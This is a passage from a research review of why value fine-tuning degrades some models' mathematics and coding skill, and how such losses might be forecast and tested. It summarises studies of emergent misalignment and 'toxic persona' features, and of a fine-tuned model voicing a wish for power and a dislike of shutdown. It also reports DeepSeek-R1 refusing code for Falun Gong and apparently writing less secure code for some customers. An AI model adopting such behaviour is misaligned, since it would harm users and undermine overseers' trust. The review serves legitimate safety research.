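Ishikawa and colleagues also tested the models on factual questions, some of which included the user's own opinion, right or wrong. The human-like models gave slightly more correct answers than the machine-like ones, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. So training a model to talk about its own feelings doesn't seem to have the same effect as training it to soothe the user. Both kinds of model had been trained away from the original, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the human-like models improved or the machine-like ones got worse.

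## Why some value training costs skill and some does not

One reasoning model lost about half of its accuracy in mathematics and science after value training, but 19 of 20 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 kept their arithmetic scores. Four mechanisms could explain such different results. Weight updates that teach values may interfere with a skill. A model may infer what kind of speaker would write the training examples and respond as that speaker in other tasks. It may pick up a format that doesn't suit technical work, such as brief reasoning. Or it may learn to associate a topic with poor help or none.

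More than one mechanism can operate at once, but they differ in which tasks they would harm and whether a new prompt would restore the skill. Most of the evidence from model internals concerns emergent misalignment rather than mathematics or code, so it is only indirect evidence about technical skill.

### Interference between weight updates

Training scores each batch of examples with a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it should have written. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, showing how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate (which sets the length of the step) and g_train for the gradient on the value examples, the step is

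$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_{\text{train}}$$

The same step also affects every other task. For a small step, the change in the loss on a task T, such as arithmetic, is approximately the gradient of T times the step:

$$L_T(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L_T(\theta) \approx g_T \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_T \cdot g_{\text{train}}$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, the training gradient is (2, 1) and the arithmetic gradient is (−1, 0.5). The dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5, so the arithmetic loss changes by about −0.1 × (−1.5) = +0.15, and the model gets worse at arithmetic. If the arithmetic gradient were (1, 0.5) instead, the loss would fall by about 0.25. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing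 Interference*, call the harmful case interference and the helpful one transfer.

If the two gradients are at right angles, the step has no first-order effect on arithmetic. Unrelated directions in a large network are usually almost at right angles. Two random directions among a million weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Real gradients aren't random, but a small overlap would explain why fine-tuning on partisan economics didn't affect GPT-4.1's arithmetic. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't reveal gradients, so outsiders can't measure the overlap.

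The rule applies to one small step, but training takes many. If a model is already good at arithmetic, the gradient of its arithmetic loss is close to zero, so the second-order term in the expansion of that loss matters more. This term grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, and it usually raises the loss. Heavy training can therefore damage a skill even if no single step conflicts with it.

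The most direct evidence comes from removing the conflict. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated gradients for general skills from small reference datasets, then removed the component of each safety gradient that lay along them. In the example above, this would turn the training gradient (2, 1) into (0.8, 1.6), whose dot product with the arithmetic gradient is zero. The average performance gain from safety training rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

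That average combines safety with general ability, so it doesn't show how much skill the method preserved. Removing part of an update also makes it smaller, which might help by itself. Sun and colleagues present interference as only one cause of the alignment tax. SAVeR², the method for training refusals by reinforcement learning, removes conflicts in a similar way. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a stricter version, which allows only weight changes that don't alter a layer's output on the internal inputs general tasks produce.

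The features a model represents, such as harmfulness or sarcasm, can also interfere with each other. Researchers describe each feature as a direction in the model's internal activity. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so these directions can't all be at right angles to each other. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing the activity 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other.

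Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by the geometry that training data shares with a direction for harmfulness. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they compared the two and found that this shared geometry pushes answers towards harm.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code and recorded how their internal activity changed. They could reconstruct the changes on other prompts from the changes on training prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. When the original model represented a prompt more like the training prompts, its activity on that prompt also changed in a more similar way. The test prompts were harmful requests and everyday questions, so the experiment shows how a change can spread but not whether it affects arithmetic.

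### How far training moves a model

How much a model forgets depends partly on how it was trained. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They tried dozens of settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then tested older skills such as programming and general knowledge. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced them.

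The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. For an original model π₀ and a trained model π, it is

$$KL(\pi_0 \| \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose the original model gives each of two equally good answers half the time. If training changes the split to 55% and 45%, the KL divergence is 0.005. If it changes the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. KL divergence measured on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The size of the change in the weights did not consistently predict forgetting.

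In a much smaller experiment that helps explain why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network to recognise digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so there were many ways to succeed. Supervised training on an arbitrary choice of correct labels made the network forget more about clothing than reinforcement learning did. But when the researchers chose the correct labels with the smallest KL divergence, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

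This suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from training a model on answers it already tends to give. That would also explain why training on refusals did much less damage when Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite them in its own words, and why reinforcement learning for empathy caused little loss of skill.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in a Qwen model of the same size. After training on science questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the heads in the original model's circuit for the task, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. But the model trained by reinforcement learning also had the larger KL divergence from the original, which seems to contradict the earlier result.

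The two findings may not contradict each other, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on older tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. The attention heads came from an analysis of chemistry questions, so their survival is weak evidence about programming skill.

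Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect older skills by itself. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports that a large pretrained model and LoRA were also necessary to avoid forgetting.

### Learning to play a character

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad answers only to medical questions, or it could learn to imitate someone who gives bad advice. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, so the model can already imitate such a person, and doing so more often is a single change that fits all the training examples.

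In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or wrong advice, then looked for features that had become more active. To test whether a feature affected behaviour, they added it to the model's activity or subtracted it while the model answered.

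The most influential feature responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character.

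A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice can become misaligned on other topics too. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this broad misalignment with misalignment confined to the training topic, and found the broad solution much easier to learn by measures of efficiency and stability. A plausible reason is that the narrow solution requires the model to learn to limit its bad answers to medicine, and a dataset made up entirely of bad medical answers contains no examples of good answers on other topics.

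A model imitating a character who is bad at mathematics, such as a careless pupil, has to make that character's mistakes. In the Big Five experiment, prompting Llama-3-70B to act neurotic roughly halved its mathematics score, although the model could still do the calculations.

But a model can take on a harmful persona without becoming less competent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. The toxic persona result fits that of the GPT-4.1 model trained on right-leaning musical taste, which gave the most extreme political answers but kept its arithmetic skill. The experiment also suggests a possible explanation for the results of the model trained on false food-safety claims, which may have learned to play someone who gets things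 wrong. However, nobody has looked for such a feature in that model, and getting a fact wrong is different from miscalculating.

Carelessness with code seems to be partly separate from a hostile character, so training that removes the hostility doesn't necessarily make the code secure. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples almost eliminated its misaligned answers, and training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

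Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They fine-tuned six models on harmful data and asked them 822 questions. The further a question was from the training data, measured by the original model's internal activity, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Distance shouldn't matter much if a model has switched completely to an evil character. In a comparison of four models, the average correlation was −0.08 for those that were only prompted to act evil.

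But the four correlations behind that average varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. For one model, Olmo, the correlation with distance was about as strong with an evil prompt (−0.663) as after fine-tuning (−0.645). The results are evidence against a complete switch of character, but they are consistent with a character that appears more strongly in settings like the training data.

The distance between the training topic and the test alone also can't explain the effects on arithmetic. Food safety is no closer to arithmetic word problems than economics is, but only the model trained on false food-safety claims lost much of its score.

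### Undoing earlier training

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning only weakens the model's earlier alignment training and teaches it nothing new about character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further fine-tuning on insecure code. The pretrained model and the one fine-tuned on insecure code assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a very low probability.

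Giordani then drew a line from the pretrained model's average internal activity to that of the instruction-following model, and measured where the fine-tuned model fell along it. The fine-tuned model was close to the instruction-following model in early layers but moved back towards the pretrained one in deeper layers, which is consistent with erosion. But the line covers only one direction, so the fine-tuned model may also have moved a long way in others.

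Giordani also compares gradients from two datasets that contain identical insecure programs. Only in one dataset did the user ask for insecure code, for teaching. Giordani reports that the two sets of gradients were often at right angles or opposed after subtracting a mean. If this was the mean of both sets together, some opposition is inevitable. For example, if two equal groups average 4 and 6, subtracting the overall mean of 5 leaves −1 and +1. The result suggests that the user's request changes what the model learns from the same code, but it is weak evidence that what the model learns from one dataset conflicts with what it learns from the other.

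Other results don't fit a simple return to the pretrained model. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Zhang and colleagues found that the harmlessness of misaligned models' answers to individual questions correlated with that of their pretrained originals at only about 0.3 on average. GPT-4.1 moved right after training on right-leaning economics and left after training on left-leaning economics, so at least one of those shifts can't be a return to its pretrained state.

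If erosion is the cause, a model should lose the technical skills that its later training added, such as following instructions or reasoning at length, but keep what it learned in pretraining. Erosion could partly explain why training on short refusals damaged s1.1-32B, but it can't alone explain why that model ended up worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it was built from.

### Learning a different format or length

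Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce everything about its examples, including their length and layout. Accuracy should therefore fall most on long problems, reasoning models should lose more than models that answer directly, and forcing the model to write at length should restore much of its accuracy.

The severe damage from training on short refusals fits this account, but the last prediction still needs testing. Rewriting the refusals helped, which supports both the format explanation and the idea that changing the model less preserves skill.

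The two explanations may be closely related. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model that gives one-token answers, where a correct answer can come in several styles. Training on correct answers in only one style can shift the model's boundary between right and wrong answers, so it forgets things it used to get right. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct style equally, so it avoids this problem if the model starts with no preference between styles. In the digit experiment, an arbitrary choice among correct labels similarly caused forgetting.

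Format also affects what a model learns internally. Li and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from each fine-tuned model. In Qwen, the directions learned from bad medical advice and from unpopular tastes in art and music had a cosine similarity of 0.80. The direction learned from the same medical content presented as code had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical direction. Across their tests, changing the format while keeping the content cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

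Response length can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. The quick cure that Wang and colleagues found may deserve a check for the same effect.

Format can't explain every loss. It doesn't account for the damage from false food-safety claims, and reply length explained little of the warm models' extra errors.

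### Associating a topic with poor help

A model can also learn to refuse or give a worse answer when a particular name or subject comes up. Its performance would then drop only in those contexts, and its ordinary benchmark scores would not change. DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong fit this pattern well. The evidence that it writes worse code for Tibetan customers is weaker, and nobody has traced either effect to particular features or weights.

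The results on distance are the most relevant evidence from inside other models. They show that a bad habit can be strongest on topics close to the training data, although they concern harmful answers rather than bad code.

Training on a political topic can change a model's answers without damaging its other skills only if the model handles the two somewhat separately. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for this separation in individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on six topics, including crime and immigration, and identified the neurons whose activity differed most between the two versions.

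General political neurons were those that stood out on all six topics, and the rest were classed as topic-specific. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. Copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mostly affected answers on their own topic.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the general neurons while training on one topic at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical shift on the other five topics fell by about a third, from 0.63 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 (fully left-leaning) to +1 (fully right-leaning). The paper's figure of 20.6% appears to be the absolute difference of 0.21. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce the shift.

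If political stance depends on a limited set of neurons, training could change a model's politics without affecting its arithmetic, as happened with GPT-4.1. But two-thirds of the spillover remained after freezing, so these neurons can't be the only ones involved. The general neurons made up 4.35% of the total and the topic-specific ones 0.65%. The researchers chose the combined 5% as their cut-off, so these figures don't show how much of a network is political.

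The political neurons might also help with calculation. The study measured general usefulness only by the answers' grammar and relevance to the political questions. A better test would be to switch off the political neurons and see whether scores on mathematics and code change. If the scores stayed the same, the separation would extend to technical skill.

### Matching the mechanisms to the cases

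No single mechanism fits every case. In the table, "tested" means an experiment varied or measured the proposed cause, and "partly tested" means the experiment left another explanation open or used a closely related case. "Plausible" means the mechanism fits but lacks a direct test, and "unlikely" means the results count against it.

| Case | Interference | Persona | Format or length | Topic association |
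|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan economics: no clear loss in arithmetic | Plausible: the gradients barely overlap | Plausible: a partisan can still add | Tested: the format did no harm | Plausible: any loss is limited to political tasks |
| False food-safety claims: large loss in arithmetic | Plausible | Plausible: a character who dismisses careful measurement | Unlikely: matched datasets did no harm | Unlikely: the loss spread beyond food |
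| DeepSeek-R1: refusals for Falun Gong | Unlikely: R1 could still plan the code | Plausible | Unlikely: R1 often reasoned at length | Tested: refusals rose when the prompt named the group |
| DeepSeek-R1: less secure code for Tibet | Unlikely: the loss depends on the prompt | Plausible | Plausible: less checking of the code | Partly tested: the effect itself is uncertain |
| Toxic comments: messier code | Plausible | Plausible: a careless character | Plausible | Unlikely: the coding tasks were ordinary ones |
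| Harmful advice: small average loss of skill | Plausible | Tested for misalignment, not for skill | Plausible: longer answers hit the test's limit | Tested for misalignment, not for skill |
| Short refusals: large loss in reasoning | Partly tested, in other refusal training | Plausible: a character who declines to engage | Partly tested: rewriting restored most of the accuracy | Unlikely: harmless mathematics suffered |
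| Warm replies: more factual errors | Plausible | Partly tested: a warm prompt had similar but weaker effects | Tested: length explained little of the gap | Partly tested: the gap was larger with sad users |

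## Can the cost be predicted before training?

Most research on predicting the effects of fine-tuning concerns a model's behaviour. The best methods do clearly better than chance, but they often misjudge the size of a change and sometimes its direction. There is much less evidence on predicting whether training on political or moral content will make a model worse at code or mathematics, and no simple rule fits the known cases.

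### Previewing a fine-tune with a few examples

A cheap way to guess what fine-tuning will do is to put some of the training examples in a prompt. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five random question-and-answer pairs from a training set, measured its politics and repeated this with five different draws. They describe the method as a preview of the direction of a shift and roughly which topics it will affect. The table shows average shifts across topics outside the training data, where a negative number is a move to the right:

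| Training data | Five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | about +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Popular taste in music | about +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Classical taste in music | +0.11 | −0.03 |

The preview predicted the effects of fine-tuning well for left-leaning economics and popular music. It showed almost none of the effect for right-leaning economics, and it predicted the wrong direction for classical music, although the shift after fine-tuning was small. One possible reason is that any opinionated examples make GPT-4.1 more likely to express its existing left-leaning views, which would hide a slant to the right. If so, a developer should compare the preview with one that uses balanced examples.

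Graham and colleagues also tried the method on a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned to claim to be conscious. That model expressed 20 related attitudes, such as wanting more power or disliking shutdown, 31.5% of the time on average. With ten training examples in its prompt, the original GPT-4.1 expressed them 27.4% of the time. The averages are close, but the rates for individual attitudes differed by 14 percentage points on average. The fine-tuned model said it wanted more power 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the prompted model. It expressed sadness about conversations ending 24% of the time, compared with 2% for the prompted model.

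The preview failed for insecure code. Answers to general questions scored 94.2 out of 100 for alignment when the examples were in the prompt, but 87.8 after fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues consider this the expected result, because a prompt can't override safety training, but it still means the preview would not have warned a developer about the lower score.

Examples in a prompt may also affect different questions than fine-tuning does. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning did the most harm on questions close to the training data. When they put eight harmful answers in the prompts of four models, more distant questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of +0.429 between distance and harmfulness. Those eight answers didn't come from the training data, so this doesn't directly test whether putting training examples in a prompt can predict the effects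 of fine-tuning.

None of these previews included a skill test. Graham and colleagues report no GSM8K results for GPT-4.1 with five false food-safety answers in its prompt, though that test would be easy to run.

### Asking a model to read the training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 prediction questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour. A typical question is whether training a certain model on a certain dataset will make it significantly more deceptive, and by more than harmless training would. They tested forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets the forecasters hadn't seen. The answer was yes for about 22% of these questions.

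They scored the forecasts partly by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a random case where the behaviour got worse than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a probability, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models predicting how training would change their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. In the best method, which scored 0.801, one model reads the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly those patterns push towards each kind of bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with how often each behaviour got worse in earlier fine-tunes and how often the target model already shows it.

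The combined forecast depends almost entirely on the dataset's highest rating for any one of the bad behaviours. That rating is a good predictor of how many behaviours actually get worse, with a correlation of 0.79.

The probabilities themselves are only moderately informative. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probabilities, so lower is better. Always answering 22% would score about 0.172 on this test, and the best method scored 0.134. The researchers also gave the same information to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for a probability. It ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%.

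Chen and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions and trained on only 1,000 examples at a time, so the method may work less well for open conversations or larger datasets. The 16 outcomes they tested were failures of behaviour, such as sycophancy, rather than losses of skill in mathematics or programming.

### Looking inside the model before training

Other methods use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. According to Li and colleagues' summary, *Persona Vectors* (2025) compares a model's activations under two opposite instructions, such as being evil and being kind. The difference between the averages gives a direction for the trait:

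$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{kind}}$$

A developer can then compare where the training answers and the model's own answers to the same prompts lie along this direction. If the training answers lie much further towards "evil", the data probably pushes the model that way.

A related forecast worked fairly well for models fine-tuned on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a model's original weights to estimate how fine-tuning will shift it. The estimates had a correlation of 0.785 to 0.800 with the actual shifts, and the pattern was already in place after 20 of 375 training steps. But the correlation was only slightly weaker when the user had requested the insecure code for teaching, and training on such code didn't make models broadly misaligned in earlier work. Accurately predicting how a model will shift may therefore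 not show whether the shift is harmful.

A misalignment direction learned from one dataset may also not work for another. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a version of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction learned from insecure code increased it to 15.28%.

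Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate fine-tuning without changing any weights. They averaged the model's activations over the training examples and added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions. The training data had hidden biases towards pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City, but screening by people and language models had removed anything that looked related to them. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named each favourite:

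| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases, but for Reagan it missed most of the change. The model's preference for New York fell after training on the biased data, contrary to the prediction, but it fell even further, to 0.8%, after training on neutral data. Compared with this control, the biased data slightly increased the preference. The method missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself.

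These numbers probably also overstate how well the method works. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and used the best result as their prediction, but a developer who hasn't trained the model yet wouldn't know which result was best.

Zhang and colleagues predicted which questions a misaligned model would answer badly. They recorded the original model's activations on each question, then fitted a statistical model that used them to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, it explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. These activations therefore help predict where misalignment will appear. But the method also needs some scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start training.

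### Tracing harmful behaviour to training examples

Gradients could provide a more direct forecast, since training on an example should make answers with similar gradients more likely. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested this on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched those of harmful answers from a model trained on insecure code. Here AUC is the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one:

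| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

After fine-tuning, the signal was strong in Mistral but weak in Qwen. Before fine-tuning, when a forecast would be useful, the signal was barely better than guessing in Qwen and tended to rank the examples the wrong way round in Mistral. The sampling error is only about 0.005 with this many code examples, so chance in choosing them can't explain Mistral's result. The test also used harmful answers from a model that had already gone wrong, which a developer wouldn't have before training.

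Gradients measured before training can help identify risky examples when researchers supply known harmful answers for comparison, although they did little to reveal the danger of insecure code. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score 939,343 ordinary training examples, then removed the 20% whose gradients were closest to those of harmful answers. A different Qwen model trained on the remaining data gave in to one kind of attack 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data.

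### Predictions that failed

People's guesses about political effects can also be wrong. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from coastal US states and another to name teams from the South. Each dataset had just under 100 examples, and each answer was just a team's name. Terry wrote nine political questions in advance and predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

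Both models changed in mostly the same way. Their answers became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. Both also often gave 0 out of 9 for support of the US immigration enforcement agency, where the original model had given 5.

Some of this may be damage rather than a new political outlook. When asked to explain their ratings, the trained models often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. One explanation for supporting abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry also suggests that the models may simply have learned to state opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. Training a third model to name favourite colours would have helped to test this. The experiment did not test mathematics or coding, so the models may also have lost skills that nobody measured.

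Graham and colleagues made a similar guess about the politics of country music and pop, and they were right. The results might differ because their training answers were conversational and gave the model more evidence about the speaker than a team's name does.

Training on text with little or no political content can also change a model's politics. In one informal experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the nineteenth-century naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. It then labelled almost all of the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. Training on the rewritten excerpts still made GPT-4.1 significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass. A smaller shift remained when half of the text was in Wallace's original style. Checking the content alone would not have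 predicted the shift, but considering who writes in that style might have. The experiment appears to have used only one training run per dataset.

Data that seems harmless can cause misalignment too. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did too, though to a lesser degree.

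Part of any change may be unpredictable drift. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' favourite animals changed even when the training data had no bias towards any animal. Some preferences became stronger, others weaker, and some rose briefly before returning to normal. Preferences that were stronger at the start fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The initial strength of a preference could therefore be used to predict how much it would fluctuate, but not in which direction.

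### Forecasting a loss of skill

Few studies have tried to forecast technical skill. Reddy and colleagues used gradients to predict which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training on mathematics. Their AUC of 0.684 is better than chance, but it doesn't show whether losses from training on values can be predicted.

The KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting can be measured only after training, because it compares the trained model with the original. It also hasn't predicted forgetting consistently. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), models with higher KL divergence from the original forgot more mathematics and instruction following after training on one dataset, but often kept more of their instruction following after training on biomedical questions. Each correlation came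 from only six results, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

How well a model learned something in pretraining may be a better guide to whether fine-tuning will make it forget. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on chemistry text, then measured what it had forgotten from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The model forgot least about the examples it could already predict well after pretraining. This might help explain why GPT-4.1 usually kept its grade-school arithmetic, which is common in pretraining text, while s1.1-32B lost the long reasoning it had learned more recently. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on value training.

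The most practical forecast may be a short trial run. *TuneAhead* (2026) proposes training for a small number of steps and measuring the drop on an unrelated task:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{trial}}$$

If GSM8K accuracy falls from 94% to 90% during the trial, ΔP is 4 percentage points. The paper describes early forgetting as surprisingly predictive of later problems. A trial takes much less compute than a full run, though it isn't strictly a prediction before training.

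A trial may not need many tests. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), most of a Qwen model's older skills rose and fell together as researchers varied the settings for training on science. For that task, 23 sets of three tests led to the same choice of model as the full collection of tests. On two other tasks, relying on one of these sets would have lost at most 1.4 points.

Those were technical tasks, however, and value training can damage one skill without affecting others. R1 1776, for example, got worse at word problems only in Chinese. Three tests could easily miss a loss like that.

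### Checking simple rules against known cases

The experiments suggest several warning signs that a developer could check without any training. The table applies five simple rules to ten fine-tunes. They predict a loss of more than 5 percentage points when:

- someone other than the model wrote the answers, a rough stand-in for the gap in wording that Xie and colleagues blame for lost reasoning
- the answers are mostly false or bad advice
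- the model has fewer than 10 billion weights
- training makes at least three passes over the data
- training updates all the weights instead of using LoRA.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.1's size, so its listing as large in the table is an assumption. "Harmful data" is the average over the thirteen datasets Domingues and colleagues used. The refusal results for s1.1-32B come from Huang and colleagues, and those for s1.1-7B from Xie and colleagues.

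| Fine-tune | Outside author | False answers | Small model | Many passes | All weights | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, right-leaning economics | Loss | No loss | No loss | Loss | Unknown | −0.5 pp |
| GPT-4.1, accurate food advice in a wellness voice | Loss | No loss | No loss | Loss | Unknown | −0.1 pp |
| GPT-4.1, false food advice | Loss | Loss | No loss | Loss | Unknown | −16.2 pp |
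| Gemma-3-4B, harmful data | Loss | Loss | Loss | No loss | No loss | −5.9 pp |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful data | Loss | Loss | Loss | No loss | No loss | +1.0 pp |
| Ministral-3-14B, harmful data | Loss | Loss | No loss | No loss | No loss | −6.7 pp |
| s1.1-32B, short refusals | Loss | No loss | No loss | Loss | Loss | −30.9 pp |
| s1.1-32B, refusals with long reasoning | Loss | No loss | No loss | Loss | Loss | −7.1 pp |
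| s1.1-7B, short refusals | Loss | No loss | Loss | Loss | Loss | −39.3 pp |
| s1.1-7B, the same refusals in its own words | No loss | No loss | Loss | Loss | Loss | −9.1 pp |

None of these rules beats predicting a loss every time, which would be right in seven of the ten cases. The rules about authorship and passes are each right in six, and the rules about falsehood and model size are each right in five. In the seven cases where the method is known, the rule about updating all the weights is right in five, while predicting a loss every time would be right in six.

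Some of the rules are too crude. Counting passes alone is misleading, because four passes over 100 examples is far less training than one pass over 10,000. The authorship rule is wrong about the refusals that s1.1-7B rewrote, because they still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. But it correctly implies that rewriting would help, since the original refusals lowered accuracy by 39.3 points.

The causes are also hard to separate. All four refusal fine-tunes used a reasoning model, made five passes over the data and updated all the weights, so any of these could have contributed to the losses. None of the five rules explains why Qwen3-8B kept its skill after training on harmful data when Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-3-14B did not.

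Combining rules gives a much better fit. Predicting a loss whenever the answers are false or training updates all the weights gets nine of the ten cases right, missing only Qwen3-8B, if we assume that OpenAI's service doesn't update all the weights. But a combination that fits is easy to find when the results are already known, especially with five rules and only ten cases. The 5-point threshold and the cases were also chosen after the results were known. The combined rule is worth testing on new fine-tunes, with predictions recorded before training.

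## Testing for the effect and limiting it

Nobody can yet reliably predict how much technical skill a model will lose through value training, so developers have to measure the loss afterwards. A good test has to detect both a general loss of skill and one that appears only in certain contexts. Several remedies exist, but researchers have tested most of them for their effect on a model's values, not on its technical skill.

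### A test for each kind of loss

A developer could run the test in five steps:

1. Train several value-trained copies of the original model and several matched controls like those in EMERGE, each with a different random seed.
2. Choose mathematics problems that are hard enough for the original model to get some wrong, and coding tasks that involve passwords, databases or uploaded files. Unit tests check whether the code works, and a security scanner checks whether it is safe.
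3. Write several versions of each task. One has no context, one mentions an unfamiliar but uncontroversial customer, one mentions a politically sensitive customer, and one comes from a user who is upset or suggests a wrong answer.
4. Run every model on every version, and count refusals, broken code and insecure code separately. Otherwise, a model that refuses the hardest tasks could appear to write safer code.
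5. Retry the failed tasks with more attempts, a higher length limit and an instruction to check the work carefully.

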